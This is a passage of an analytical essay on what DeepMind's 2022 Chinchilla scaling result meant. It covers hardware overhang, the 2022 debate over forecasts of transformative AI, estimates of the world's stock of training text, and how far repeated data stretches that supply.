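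At GPT-3's measured speed, the same 10,000 V100s would have done the arithmetic for LLaMA-65B in 26 days. But with 4-million-token batches, each V100 would have had only 400 tokens to work on per step, a fifth of a 2,048-token passage, while Meta's A100s had about 2,000 each. OpenAI would have had to split every passage, or the model itself, across several chips. The extra traffic between them would have slowed training, so 26 days is probably too low. LLaMA-13B would have been easier. At GPT-3's speed, 1,000 V100s, a tenth of what OpenAI had in 2020, could have trained it in about 37 days, with each chip handling 4,000 tokens per step.

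By 2021, existing hardware was largely sufficient to train a smaller model for longer. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 2,240 A100s, according to Google's benchmarking note, slightly more chips than Meta used for LLaMA. At LLaMA's training speed, those chips could have trained a model like LLaMA-65B in 19 days, using less compute than Megatron-Turing NLG did.

Most of the text was available too. The Common Crawl snapshots Meta used dated from 2017 to 2020, and C4, which made up another 15 per cent of the training data, was public by 2020. Developers would still have had to collect and clean more than a trillion tokens, and those who believed the 2020 scaling law had no reason to do so.

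LLaMA is good evidence that 2021 computers could train a 65-billion-parameter model on over a trillion tokens in a few weeks, and fair evidence that 2020 computers could have trained a 13-billion-parameter one. It is weaker evidence that such models would have matched LLaMA, because OpenAI had neither the 2021 change to the network nor Meta's filtered text.

LLaMA also bears on the older idea of a hardware overhang, in which surplus chips run many copies of a finished system. LLaMA-13B needs about a thirteenth of the arithmetic that GPT-3 does to generate a token, and Touvron and colleagues note that it can run on a single V100. The 10,000 chips used to train GPT-3 could therefore have run up to 10,000 copies of a model about as capable as GPT-3. The factor of four in training compute is small by comparison, although part of the reduction in running cost came from Meta deliberately training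 its small models on more data than the best division of training compute between model size and data would call for.

None of LLaMA's runs approached PaLM's compute, and at that scale the supply of text is a bigger difficulty than the number of chips. Meta's training text totaled about 1.4 trillion tokens, even with books and Wikipedia articles counted roughly twice. The balanced PaLM, a smaller model trained for longer, would have needed almost double that.

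## The forecasting debate of 2022: whether the result meant stronger AI sooner

DeepMind published its result at the end of March 2022, and forecasters began arguing about it within days. They wanted to know when AI would become strong enough to transform the economy, and several of their estimates relied on OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, which DeepMind had just shown to be wrong. Meta would not release LLaMA for another eleven months, so forecasters had evidence from only one large model, along with published constants that overstated the savings in compute.

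### Better models on the same budget

Clark (2022) wrote in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 290* that language models were about to get much better "without costing more to develop". Later that year Nardo made the same point, arguing that laboratories had divided their compute badly and so could improve their models at once, without waiting for new algorithms or bigger budgets. Nardo called this "low-hanging fruit" and concluded that powerful AI would come sooner, but ranked that conclusion fifth in confidence among eight implications of the result.

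Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in the comments on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), posted two days after the paper came out. He said people now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than earlier projections had assumed. Jacob Hilton replied that this mattered only if the result amounted to several years of progress beyond what was already expected, and he thought it came nowhere near that.

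Hilton's reply has held up well. By the corrected formula, the saving on Gopher equals about eight months of ordinary progress. A forecaster who had assumed training methods would keep improving should have moved the predicted date of stronger AI earlier by less than eight months, because the forecast already included some of that gain.

The result looks much bigger to someone who had projected the 2020 law far into the future. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, had plotted test scores against loss to predict how quickly larger models would improve. In the comments, one participant extended DeepMind's graphs by eye and concluded that the new division of compute between model size and training data would achieve with 10^25 FLOP what the 2020 law predicted for 10^27. Existing models already used close to 10^25 FLOP, and the participant took this as a reason to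 distrust forecasts based on test scores.

Finnveden objected that the sketch ignored a contradiction in the 2020 law, which predicted lower losses than its limited text allowed. Finnveden's projections had accounted for extra text at large scale. The two laboratories had also measured loss on different text with different tokens, so their curves could not be compared directly. The participant accepted this and dropped the estimate.

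The hundredfold figure was about right for a laboratory that followed the 2020 law exactly. In Gundlach and colleagues' version, the law allocates 10^27 FLOP to a model with 187 trillion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, a model with 315 billion parameters and 5.4 trillion tokens reaches the same loss with 10^25 FLOP. At Gopher's compute the factor is only about six, so the mistake would have wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. However, no laboratory was following the law that strictly, and 10^27 FLOP is about 300,000 times the largest budget in DeepMind's equal-compute experiment. The hundredfold figure therefore describes a mistake that laboratories might have made later, rather than how much better they could have used the compute they had in 2022.

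### Why one well-known forecast moved later

Finnveden told the other participants that whether they should move their forecasts earlier or later depended on how they had made them. Someone who projected test scores should expect powerful AI sooner, while someone who used Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the best-known forecast of the time, should expect it later.

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, which would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report gave a 10 per cent chance of it by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

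The report estimated the compute needed in several ways. The part that DeepMind's result affected is called the neural network anchor, and it works in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and assume that transformative AI will need a model that takes about as much to run. This fixes the number of parameters, N.
2. Use a scaling law to find how much training data, D, a model of that size needs.
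3. Multiply the two to get the training compute.
4. Estimate when somebody will be able to afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

In the second step, Cotra had assumed that D grows as N^0.8, largely because of the 2020 law. DeepMind's result makes the exponent 1. Since compute is proportional to N × D, it grows as N^2 instead of N^1.8, which raises the training compute for a large model by a factor of N^0.2. In the first thread, Hilton gave the example that if transformative AI needs a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, the change multiplies its training compute by 100,000^0.2, which is 10. Hilton thought this would move the forecast date a few years later, to the extent that a forecaster relied on this anchor.

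A participant in Finnveden's thread reran the calculation and got a much larger effect, with the median compute rising by a factor of about 300. Most of the increase came from correcting the starting point, which Hilton's example left out, and only a small part came from the exponent. Cotra had assumed that a model with a trillion parameters needs about 160 billion data points, but DeepMind's table gives 21.2 trillion tokens, or 134 times as many.

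nostalgebraist agreed that the result lengthened Cotra's forecast, but thought this exposed a flaw in the method. The model waits for a network that is sufficiently expensive to run, so a discovery that makes smaller networks better pushes the date back. It takes no account of the fact that the networks available in the meantime keep improving. In nostalgebraist's view the real date should come sooner, unless finding enough text became a practical problem. Kokotajlo suggested an obvious repair, which was to lower the estimate of how many parameters transformative AI needs.

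The table shows how much the two ways of reasoning differ. It starts from the 10^27 FLOP model that the 2020 law recommends, then applies DeepMind's finding to a model of the same size and to one with the same predicted loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the 2020 law exactly | 187 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 10^27 |
| Same size, 20 tokens per parameter | 187 trillion | 3,700 trillion | 4 × 10^30 |
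| Same predicted loss, best division | 0.3 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 10^25 |

Training a model of the same size takes about 4,000 times as much compute, while reaching the same loss takes a hundredth as much. The larger training run also produces a far better model, a benefit the neural network anchor leaves out. Anyone who wanted the original model could still train it with the old recipe and the original amount of compute.

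One defence of Cotra's method assumes that evolution divided the brain's resources between size and experience about as well as possible, so a model of the brain's size would need as much data as the best division calls for. But evolution probably favoured size, because a longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it reproduces, while a bigger brain mostly needs more food. Nardo's figures support this. A person who takes in 100,000 words a day for 50 years, at two tokens per word, receives 3.65 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on nearly 400 times as many, with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. By DeepMind's standard the brain is severely undertrained, and a much smaller network might match it if trained on enough text. The argument's weakness is that it counts only words, while people also learn from sight, touch and whatever evolution built in.

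The choice of anchor also changes Nardo's own trend lines. If language models had kept growing as they did from 2018 to 2022, they would have reached 10^15 parameters, one guess at the brain's size, in 2031. With the same compute, but divided between parameters and training data as DeepMind proposed, they would reach it in 2034. But if transformative AI needs as much language as two million years of human ancestors might have heard, about 146 trillion tokens, DeepMind's division moves the date from 2030 to 2027.

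In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra counted DeepMind's result as a reason to expect that training would need more data, but she still moved her forecast earlier. She gave transformative AI a 35 per cent chance by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reasons were that less capable systems might already be transformative, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that progress had been surprisingly fast.

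The dispute over the exponent mattered less than another number in the model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra had assumed better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 30 per cent more effective each year, while later measurements put the gain at about 200 per cent. Over ten years that difference multiplies to a factor of more than 4,000. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and then lowered its rate, because she suspected that narrow tasks overstated progress. DeepMind's better division was one of many gains that her low rate did not account for, so it mainly affected the fourth step of her model, while most of the 2022 discussion was about the second.

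### The runner with untied shoelaces

Nardo also argued for an earlier date on the grounds that researchers might invent better learning methods. Under the 2020 law, models learned nearly all they could from 300 billion tokens and improved mainly by growing. Nardo saw little reason to expect models to use parameters more efficiently, because the human brain has far more of them than any language model. Under DeepMind's law, the main inefficiency is the amount of text that models need. People learn from a tiny fraction of that amount, which suggests that new methods could learn more from each token.

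Felix Hofstätter replied that this could just as well delay stronger AI. He argued that progress would depend more on new ideas once text ran short. Compute was likely to keep growing, but nobody could be sure that researchers would keep having new ideas.

Nardo answered with an analogy. A friend is running a marathon and reaches halfway in an hour and a half, so you guess she will finish in four hours. Then you hear that her shoelaces have been untied the whole time. You should now expect her to finish sooner, because her time so far is more impressive than it looked, and she may notice and tie the laces.

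Paradiddle, another commenter, called the analogy misleading because everybody knows how to tie shoelaces, while nobody knew how to make language models learn from much less text. Research programmes can stagnate for long periods for lack of an insight.

I find the analogy much better suited to DeepMind's actual finding than to the argument Nardo used it for.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the 2022 paper that introduced Chinchilla, showed laboratories how to divide their compute between model size and training text. Those that had been training oversized models on too little text could correct this immediately. Nobody had a comparable method for training models to learn as much from less text.

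Matt Goldenberg questioned the reasoning on other grounds. Discovering a large gain is evidence that large gains exist, but it also leaves one fewer to discover, and which effect is larger depends on what the forecaster believed before. Suppose a forecaster is sure that five large gains are available. After DeepMind's paper, four remain, so the outlook for further gains is slightly worse. Now suppose the forecaster gives even odds to one gain or ten, and thinks that researchers are ten times as likely to have found something by now if there are ten. The expected number before the paper was 5.5. After it, the forecaster should be 91 per cent confident that there were ten, which leaves an expected total of about eight still to find.

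Another commenter, jacob_cannell, accepted that models learn inefficiently from text and concluded that the existing recipe would never reach general intelligence because it needs far too much data. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten judged that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had yet been necessary. That counts against jacob_cannell's conclusion but gives little support to the shoelace argument, which predicted a particular kind of improvement and not just continued progress.

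### The bend in the loss curve

DeepMind's paper also contained a hint that extra compute might improve models less than people had hoped. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss their models reached at each amount of compute, on logarithmic axes. The 2020 law predicts a straight line, but the lines they fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the points had different slopes, so the curve bends. They concluded only that even smaller models might be best for large compute budgets, and left further analysis for later work.

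nostalgebraist read the bend as a sign of diminishing returns. A bigger model approaches its lowest possible loss in fewer steps, and that lowest loss is itself lower. The gain in speed fades as models grow, which leaves only the slower improvement. nostalgebraist also suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule had made models trained on little text look worse than they were. If so, OpenAI had overestimated how much additional text helps. This does not contradict the advice to use more text, because that advice depends on how text compares with model size, and both could help less than people had believed.

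The floor in DeepMind's formula is a simpler explanation for the bend in the line, which can occur without any change in how models learn. With the corrected constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. But the floor stays constant, so the total loss falls by about 10 per cent between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP and by less than 4 per cent between 10^23 and 10^24.

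Finnveden was surprised that the loss could never fall below 1.69, having seen an estimate of about 0.7 for ideal prediction of text. Another participant pointed out that the 0.7 was in bits per character and the 1.69 in nats per token. At a little over four characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character, which is roughly consistent with the older estimate.

Nardo considered whether the result should make forecasters expect stronger AI later, since DeepMind's formula predicts a higher loss than OpenAI's for most combinations of model size and amount of training text. Nardo decided that the comparison was unreliable, because OpenAI's formula has no minimum loss and so must fail at large scale. Forecasters who had trusted that formula did need to lower their expectations, but only because it had predicted impossibly low losses.

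The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues adds to the case for lower returns because it estimates a higher floor for the loss. Increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.066 nats under the published constants and by 0.048 under the corrected ones. So forecasters in 2022 overestimated both how much compute a better split between model size and training data would save and how much the next scale-up would help.

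### Overhang or ordinary progress

Every improvement in efficiency shows, in hindsight, that older computers could have done more. The image recognition study that Cotra relied on found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a landmark program of 2012, with 44 times less compute. By a loose definition, then, the computers of 2012 had a 44-fold overhang, but nobody could have used it then because it depended on seven years of separate discoveries. This definition is no use as a warning, because it identifies an overhang only after methods have improved.

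People like Jones feared a gain that would be large compared with ordinary progress, that laboratories could adopt quickly on the chips they already had, and that outsiders would not see coming. DeepMind's result fits the last part best. Matthew Barnett, in tweets that the blog New Savanna reproduced, immediately pointed out that Chinchilla had beaten the MMLU forecasts, though part of that lead had come earlier, with Gopher. Even Google seems to have been surprised. A participant in Finnveden's thread quoted an unnamed Google employee as saying "we find out about this stuff the same way you do", meaning from Twitter.

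Laboratories adopted the result quickly but took longer to release models that used it. They did not have to invent anything or buy new chips, and by September 2022 Nardo described DeepMind's law as the majority view. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Google announced PaLM 2 that May, and Willison's *PaLM 2* quotes its statement that the largest version was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute. irhum's *Thoughts on Chinchilla* describes an industry-wide shift to smaller models trained for longer. Laboratories needed about a year to gather text and train, and a year of ordinary progress was a larger gain than the twofold saving.

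The case for an overhang fails because the saving in compute was too small to meet Hilton's test, which required several years of unexpected progress. A hundredfold saving, just as unexpected and adopted just as quickly, would have passed that test and matched what Jones described. The same mistaken scaling law would have hidden it, so the laboratories would have had no more warning than they had of the actual result.

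## The 2022 text count: whether a hundredfold scale-up would run out of words

The better division helped about as much as doubling the compute that laboratories had already used. Jones had worried about compute that companies could buy but had not yet bought. In July 2020 the usual estimate for GPT-3's compute was $5 million, and in *Are we in an AI overhang?* Jones guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Given those budgets, Jones thought a company could plausibly spend $1 billion or more on a run a hundred times larger than GPT-3's. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving-car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

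Jones also expected compute to get cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia's V100 chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day (10^15 operations a second for a day). A gaming card cost a tenth as much and could in theory do four times the arithmetic, which would bring the price down to $25. Jones doubted that anyone could reach that price in practice, but concluded that technology companies could support runs 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's very soon. A thousandfold run would cost about $1 billion if compute became five times cheaper, compared with $5 billion at GPT-3's price.

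No company did this. Nine months later Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still believed AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but had found it much harder than expected to persuade the people who controlled them. A year after that, Google published PaLM, which had used about eight times GPT-3's compute and cost roughly $12 million. If a company could afford $1 billion, the gap between laboratories' actual and possible spending had narrowed from about 200-fold to about 80-fold.

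At PaLM's price per FLOP, $1 billion would have bought 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 670 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Whether a company could have used that much compute well depends on how much text such a training run needs.

### Jones's ten trillion tokens

Jones considered text as one of the things other than money that might stop a huge run. Jones assumed that the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 32 times its 300 billion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion. The world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words, and books are a small part of what people now write. Jones would therefore "be surprised if this was binding".

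DeepMind's experiments later supported the square-root rule. But Jones applied it to GPT-3's actual 300 billion tokens, less than a third of the right amount for GPT-3's compute, so the resulting estimate was about three times too low.

The bigger weakness is in the estimate for books, because a model can train only on digitised ones. In *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI study, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that 10 to 30 million books existed in digital form. After averaging in a second estimate, they put the total text at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, perhaps a tenth of Jones's figure.

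One reader told Jones that the real limit was data, not compute, citing a contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own 2020 scaling law. At around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, the law predicted a lower loss than was possible with the small amount of text it called for. GPT-3 had already used about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days. Jones had noticed the same contradiction and thought it strange that nobody else had picked it up, but suspected that the limit came from the short passages OpenAI had trained on, not from language itself. Another participant thought the point where the contradiction appeared was too uncertain to worry about, since it might be a hundred times higher.

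The first reader was right that text would be the tighter limit, but the argument rested on a flaw in the 2020 law and included no count of how much text existed.

### How much text a larger run needs

DeepMind's rule of thumb turns a compute budget directly into a demand for text. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND and solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6)

Training with GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP therefore requires 1.0 trillion tokens. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, a hundred times the compute requires only ten times the text.

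The table compares this with two other recipes. One is the loss formula as DeepMind first published it, which most people were using in 2022. The other is D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27, which Gundlach and colleagues derived from the 2020 law.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens by DeepMind's formula as first published | Tokens by the 2020 law |
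|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 0.10 trillion |
| 10 | 160 billion | 3.2 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 0.19 trillion |
| 100 | 510 billion | 10 trillion | 27 trillion | 0.35 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 94 trillion | 0.66 trillion |

The 2020 scaling law gave no reason to expect a shortage of text. Under that law, even a thousandfold run would have used less text than PaLM did, and less than a third of what DeepMind had collected for Gopher. Under the Chinchilla result of March 2022, the same run needed about 50 times as much text by the rule of thumb, or well over 100 times as much by the published formula. The published formula overestimated the amount. With the corrected constants, a thousandfold run needs 29 trillion tokens, which is close to the rule-of-thumb figure.

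### nostalgebraist's count

In July 2022 nostalgebraist tried to find out how much text there was to train on, and complained that the papers introducing large models made this very hard. These papers described the parameters at length and the text in a few vague sentences. Google's paper on LaMDA, for instance, gave "public forums" as the source of half the training text without naming the forums or indicating how much of their content Google had used.

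Filtered web pages were the hardest part to count. DeepMind had 506 billion tokens of them, and Google had 143 billion in the collection it later enlarged for PaLM. Neither company had described its original scrape, so outsiders could not tell whether the rest of the web held much more good text or whether the filters had already kept most of it. nostalgebraist took the repetition in PaLM's training text as an ominous sign.

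Specialised text was easier to count, because most of it sits in a few known places. Several groups had already copied much of the public code on GitHub, and nostalgebraist generously estimated that the world had about a trillion tokens of code. All the papers on the arXiv, the main online archive for physics and mathematics, contained only 21 billion tokens. A public collection of nearly 200,000 books held about 27 billion tokens, while Google had 390 billion tokens of books and DeepMind had 560 billion. Neither company had revealed which books it had or how many more it could get.

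nostalgebraist's pooled total was about 3.2 trillion tokens, a deliberate overestimate that assumed no web page appeared in both Google's and DeepMind's collections. That is only about a third more than the 2.35 trillion tokens Rae and colleagues had assembled for Gopher. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough for a training run with ten times GPT-3's compute, and PaLM had already used eight times GPT-3's compute.

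The count covers text that laboratories had reported collecting, and far more may have existed. Two months later, Nardo repeated the figure as an estimate of all publicly available text. Villalobos and colleagues summarised the count as allowing only a 1.6-fold increase over Chinchilla, although 3.2 trillion tokens is 2.3 times the 1.4 trillion Chinchilla was trained on.

DeepMind itself published conflicting figures for its text collection. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), released in the same month as the Gopher paper, has a table that lists 3.4 trillion tokens for English books alone, more than nostalgebraist's total for everything. It counts 20 million books, compared with 4 million in the Gopher paper, and slightly more web text in nine other languages combined than in English. The table totals about 5 trillion tokens, enough for a run 24 times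 the size of GPT-3's. The two papers' tables clearly describe different versions of the collection, and a reader in 2022 could not have known which was closer to what DeepMind could use.

Neither figure comes near the 10 trillion tokens that a hundredfold run needs.

### A stock that laboratories could spend once

The text DeepMind had available for Chinchilla had built up over decades, and in the case of books over centuries, as people wrote for other purposes. The unused text was also a kind of overhang, and laboratories could train on it much faster than people could write more.

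Villalobos and colleagues found that the amount of text used to train language models was doubling about every 16 months. They estimated that the world's stock of text was growing by about 7 per cent a year, and the stock of higher-quality text by only 4 or 5 per cent, about as fast as the world economy.

DeepMind's rule widens the gap between the text laboratories need and the text available. Compute in large training runs was growing fourfold a year, so a laboratory that kept up with the trend and followed the rule would have to double its training text every year. If it had already used all the good text, a year's new writing would add about 5 per cent, enough for a run with only about 10 per cent more compute.

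### Forecasts of the date

Nardo combined nostalgebraist's total with the trend lines fitted to 45 language models. If developers switched to DeepMind's division of compute in April 2022 and total compute kept growing at its old rate, they would reach 3.2 trillion tokens in December 2023. If they kept their old division, they would reach that number in May 2025.

If anything, the earlier date was too late for the largest models. Many of the 45 models were small, so Nardo's line gives only about half a trillion tokens for the spring of 2022, when Chinchilla had already used 1.4 trillion. If training data grew at the same rate from Chinchilla's total, it would reach 3.2 trillion tokens in about January 2023.

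Villalobos and colleagues built a more careful forecast that October. They projected demand for training text in two ways. In the first, they extended its historical growth. In the second, they estimated how much compute would be available each year and applied DeepMind's square-root rule to it. They also estimated the stock of text and calculated when each projection would exceed it, giving a range of uncertainty for every step.

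For the stock they separated ordinary text from "high-quality" text, such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and well-filtered web pages. They could estimate three parts of the good text fairly directly:

- digitised books, at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
- scientific papers, at 0.6 to 1 trillion
- public code, at 0.3 to 4.2 trillion

The forecasters assumed that these parts made up 30 to 50 per cent of the text in the collections that DeepMind, Google and the makers of The Pile had assembled. Scaling up accordingly, they got about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The table lists the results, with 90 per cent ranges where the forecasters calculated them.

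| Forecast | Stock of text | Basis for demand | Date of exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo | 3.2 trillion tokens | DeepMind's division from April 2022 | December 2023 |
| Nardo | 3.2 trillion tokens | Trend of 2018 to 2022 | May 2025 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | Available compute | Early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Villalobos and colleagues, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | Historical trend | Mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) |
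| Villalobos and colleagues, all text | 740 trillion words | Historical trend | 2032 (2028 to 2039) |
| Villalobos and colleagues, all text | 740 trillion words | Available compute | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

At about 1.4 tokens per word, 9 trillion words is nearly 13 trillion tokens, four times nostalgebraist's total and slightly more than a hundredfold run would need. The low end of the range would support about 40 times GPT-3's compute and the high end about 540 times, so even the high end would not have supplied enough good text for Jones's thousandfold run.

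Demand for text grows so quickly that, at the rate Nardo projected, a stock ten times as large would last only a little over two years longer.

The 9 trillion figure depends on the mixture of text that laboratories preferred in 2022. Villalobos and colleagues inferred the amount of good web text from the amount of books, papers and code, assuming that developers would keep roughly the same proportions. A developer who accepted a larger share of web pages would have more text, of somewhat lower average quality, and Villalobos and colleagues knew of no research on how much worse the resulting model would be. Their estimated exhaustion dates for all text and for good text were at least eight years apart, so this uncertainty mattered more than any error in counting books.

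In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary for Epoch AI's website, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040. They based this figure on a poll of members of their team. Epoch AI's 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, moved the date when high-quality text would run out from 2024 to perhaps 2028.

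### What running out would cost

In these forecasts, text runs out when the largest training run uses all the text there is. Larger runs could still be useful after that. Nardo assumed that once the amount of text stopped growing, developers would put all their extra compute into bigger models. Following DeepMind's law would then eventually lead them back to the oversized models DeepMind had warned against.

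Suppose a company had a hundred times GPT-3's compute but only nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens. It could train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at two tokens per parameter, and the corrected loss formula predicts the same loss as for a compute-optimal run with about 67 times GPT-3's compute. The shortage would waste about a third of the compute. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the predicted loss would match that of a compute-optimal run with about 200 times GPT-3's compute, so four fifths would be wasted. However large the model, 3.2 trillion tokens could never give a lower predicted loss than a compute-optimal run with about 630 times GPT-3's compute.

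Using the constants available in 2022, the hundredfold run would have been equivalent to only 28 times GPT-3's compute. An error in DeepMind's fitting program affected the estimates of both the saving and the severity of the text shortage.

As with Gopher, the formula may overestimate the performance of models trained on very little text for their size. A hundredfold scale-up on 3.2 trillion tokens might therefore have wasted well over a third of its compute, but it would probably still have produced a much better model than PaLM.

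### Text that the counts left out

Private writing, such as email and messages, was the obvious source of more text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the average internet user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year, which comes to about 2,000 trillion words over the life of the internet. They judged that a single rich company such as Google very likely had access to about 100 trillion, over four times what a thousandfold run needs if quality is ignored. Reaching 10,000 trillion would require recording people's text messages, phone calls and video meetings worldwide, which they considered far outside what the public would accept.

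Nardo expected this to change who could build the strongest models. Facebook, Google and Apple hold huge amounts of private text, while OpenAI and the volunteer group EleutherAI do not. Nardo also counted DeepMind among the disadvantaged. When a reader objected that DeepMind and Google had the same parent company, Nardo replied that sharing users' private data with DeepMind would probably be illegal. Governments willing to seize their citizens' data would also gain. Nardo thought one benefit was that a dozen organisations who know each other can agree on rules more easily than a large crowd.

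Speech in YouTube videos looked more accessible because anyone can watch them, but it would have to be transcribed, and the supply was limited. Users were uploading about 500 hours of video a minute. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 5 to 50 per cent of it contained speech, at 9,000 words an hour, which gives 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words a year. Closing the gap between nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens and the 10 trillion needed for a hundredfold run would take about four years of uploads at the high estimate and nearly forty at the low one.

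Pictures were far more plentiful. The largest image collection used for training held 3 billion images, and the internet held over a thousand times as many. If learning from images also helped a model with language, developers would have much more training data. Villalobos and colleagues listed this as a possibility, but they knew of no reliable scaling law for images and no good way to tell useful images from useless ones.

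Developers could also have bought more text. To simplify, Nardo had treated text as free up to 3.2 trillion tokens and unobtainable beyond that, but proposed replacing this limit with a rising price. A developer would then pay for scanning, licensing or transcription as long as another trillion tokens improved the model more than the same money spent on chips. The best model on such a budget would have more parameters and less text than DeepMind's rule recommends. In 2022 nobody had worked out what the price would be, but a company with $1 billion for one run could have paid for a lot of scanning. Some readers expected developers to generate text with their own models instead.

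The last objection was that models might learn to need less text. Villalobos and colleagues thought this particularly likely, and developers had little reason to use less while text was free. Their example was a program that learned to play Atari video games from limited data, which is quite different from learning language. They also warned that the scaling law might change again, as it had between 2020 and 2022, but they got the direction of that change wrong. They wrote that DeepMind's correction cut the recommended growth in text from fivefold to threefold for every tenfold increase in compute. The correction actually raised the recommended growth, because the 2020 law had called for less than twofold.

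Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a stronger claim about learning from less text. It accepts that training data cannot keep growing exponentially, but defines software progress as getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. On that view, a forecast that extrapolates software progress already allows for some of the shortage. The 2022 forecasts that text would run out made no such allowance. They assumed that the text needed for a given amount of compute would stay at DeepMind's ratio or follow the old trend.

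## Repeated and machine-written text: how far a limited supply stretches

The 2022 forecasts assumed that each token is useful only once. If so, nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens are too few for a hundredfold run, which needs 10 trillion. But a laboratory can train on the same text more than once, as DeepMind did with some of Chinchilla's training text. If a model learns nearly as much from repeated text as from new text, the shortage is less severe than forecast.

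Most developers in 2022 trained on their text only once. They had reason to fear overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text, so its loss on new text rises. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that repeating just 0.1 per cent of the text 100 times made a model clearly worse. However, a laboratory short of text would more likely repeat all of it a few times.

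Meta trained Galactica, a family of models for scientific work, on repeated text. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of only 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent of them from scientific papers. Meta trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on 450 billion tokens each, or about 4.25 passes. Loss on held-out text kept falling through four passes at every size. The largest model began to overfit at the start of the fifth, and Meta stopped there. The model's scores on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks did not decline.

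Taylor and colleagues suspected that the models learned more from each token either because the data was carefully selected or because it was scientific text. They did not train a comparison model on 450 billion different tokens, so Galactica shows that repeating text helped, but not how much it helped compared with new text.

### Four passes

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes through the same text. The text came from C4, a public web collection. When they repeated a model's text, they repeated all of it and reshuffled it between passes. They measured loss on text the model had never seen.

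In the main experiment, models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, but with different amounts of unique text. At the largest size, 8.7 billion parameters, loss was only 0.5 per cent higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. On 19 language tests, a 4.2-billion-parameter model's scores didn't change significantly until it had made more than about four passes over its training text.

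Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which leads to this formula for the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15.4, fitted to 182 of the runs, means each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the previous one. However many passes the model makes, the data can never be worth more than 16.4 times U unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues put the practical limit at around 16 passes, beyond which the returns shrink very fast.

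Four passes over 3.2 trillion tokens give R = 3. Since e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, the bracket is 1 + 15.4 × 0.177 = 3.73, and the text is equivalent to 11.9 trillion fresh tokens. The model trains on 12.8 trillion tokens, so the repetition wastes only 7 per cent of them. A hundredfold run needs a little over three passes.

The full formula also discounts parameters, because a model far too big for its unique text gains little from growing further. With both discounts, the corrected loss formula predicts that a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would reach the same loss as a compute-optimal run on fresh text with about 84 times GPT-3's compute, up from 67 times without repeats. For a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the equivalent rises from about 200 times to about 400 times. Repetition therefore recovers about half the compute that the shortage of text would have wasted in the smaller run,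 but more than half the compute in the larger run is still wasted.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

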